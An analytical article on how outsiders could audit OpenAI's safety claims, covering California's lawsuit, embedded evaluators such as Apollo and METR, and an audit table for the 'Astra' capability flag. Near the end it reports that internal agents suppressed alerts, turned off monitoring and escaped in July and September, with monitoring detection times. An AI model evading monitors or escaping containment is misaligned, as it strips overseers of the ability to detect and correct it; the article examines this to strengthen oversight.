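On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California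 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has cooperated with the attorney general.

None of these allegations has gone to trial. The suit could still reveal more than any of the voluntary schemes, because a court can order a company to produce internal documents and make its staff testify under oath. The case will probably move slowly, and the two sides may settle before the most useful records become public.

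European regulators may find out sooner whether developers followed the rules. They can now inspect models, restrict their sale and issue fines. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the EU code, so European officials may have a fuller version. They will need enough technical staff to use it well. In the US, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models. That could limit the damage from an accident, but it wouldn't show whether a company had followed its own safety rules.

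### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro reported that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House accord.

METR will run two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

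thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described Apollo's terms in more detail. A team of six will work with OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These are decent terms for a company's first attempt, because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

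The assessors have much less access than an employee does. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

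Staff Slack messages could matter a lot, because a warning that gets lost between teams, as one did before the Hugging Face breach, is more likely to be there than in a formal safety document.

The bigger limitation is that the first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. As announced, none of the four organizations is assigned to check whether OpenAI applied its cyber thresholds correctly. If OpenAI flagged Astra's successor too late, an assessor might notice, but probably only by chance.

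### An audit of the 7 August flag

The table below applies these questions to the Astra flag. In it, an embarrassing admission by OpenAI counts as proof, because the company had little reason to invent one.

| Question | What the public record proves | What rests on OpenAI's word | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | OpenAI announced the flag on 7 August; an outside company later also found Astra much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol | The evidence available on 6 August justified the flag | The first test results, the experts' written opinions and any Capabilities Report |
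| **Timing** | The public learned of the flag on 7 August | OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests | Dated results for every earlier version of Astra, and internal forecasts |
| **Controls** | OpenAI announced stricter rules; its isolation failed on 20 September | Staff paused all Astra work that didn't meet the rules | A complete list of Astra jobs, with the time each stopped, moved and restarted |
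| **Compute** | OpenAI published three percentages | Astra-class work lost 59.2% of its GPUs, and other work made up about 85% of the loss | GPU records for each job and model |
| **Release** | OpenAI announced the Critical finding on 1 September and began a staged release on 3 September | The safeguards reduced the risk enough | The full Safeguards Report, the SAG's recommendation and leadership's reasons |

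Astra's later scores make it very likely that the flag was correct, but they don't show what OpenAI knew when it made the decision. An auditor would compare the first results with the indicative thresholds OpenAI had set beforehand. If the SAG handled the case on its fast track, there should also be a record of that review.

The main concern about timing is that the flag may have come too late. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI began tightening security during Astra's development, so somebody may have expected trouble before August. A forecast alone is enough to require extra controls, so if staff had forecast in mid-July that Astra would become Critical, the controls of 7 August would have been about three weeks late.

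An auditor could check the controls without examining every job. Suppose OpenAI was running 500 Astra jobs on 7 August and ten of them broke the rules. An auditor who picked 50 jobs at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and picking 150 would raise the chance to about 97%. This works only if the auditor picks from a complete list of jobs, so the auditor should also compare the list with records of GPU use to find any missing jobs.

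This would be easier today because an auditor could use the job numbers in Control Room, which Raj described, to check whether each job had an approved safety case when it ran. Control Room didn't exist in August, so that month's records are probably messier.

The models could also tamper with the evidence. According to the Associated Press, California's attorney general noted that OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. The Preparedness Framework suggests keeping logs of agents' actions in a database that nobody can edit. An auditor should check that OpenAI does this before relying on the logs.

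An auditor could test OpenAI's claims about its monitoring fairly easily by replaying incidents that the system's developers had never seen. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. During the September escape, it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The September result is more convincing because the system detected a live escape rather than a replayed one.

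The compute figures are the hardest to check from outside. Outsiders can't detect a mistake in OpenAI's three percentages, because almost any three would be consistent with some set of group sizes. The framework also has no rule about where freed GPUs should go, so an audit could show how much the flag slowed OpenAI down but couldn't find a breach.

To check the release, an auditor should start with a document that OpenAI says it writes for every model it approves. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records in it why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. If this document exists for Astra, the auditor could check whether the UK institute's results amounted to one of those changes and, if so, whether OpenAI reconsidered the release.
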